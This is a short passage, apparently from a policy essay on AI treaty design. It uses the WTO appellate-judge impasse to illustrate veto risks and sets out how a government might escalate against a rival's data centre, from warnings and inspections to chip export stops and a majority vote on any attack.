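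Negotiators would also have to look for vetoes elsewhere in the process. The World Trade Organization adopts rulings in trade disputes unless every member agrees to reject them, but appointing its appeal judges takes consensus. The United States blocked new appointments, and since December 2019 the WTO has had too few judges to hear appeals. A country that loses can therefore stall a ruling by appealing. An AI treaty could avoid this by naming inspectors and their deputies in advance and keeping them in office until members agreed on replacements.

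If ministers split evenly over whether to attack a rival's data centre, the government could let the threat lapse and still act. It would warn the rival at the deadline, then request an inspection, and stop chip exports if the rival refused. An attack would still need the votes of a majority of ministers.
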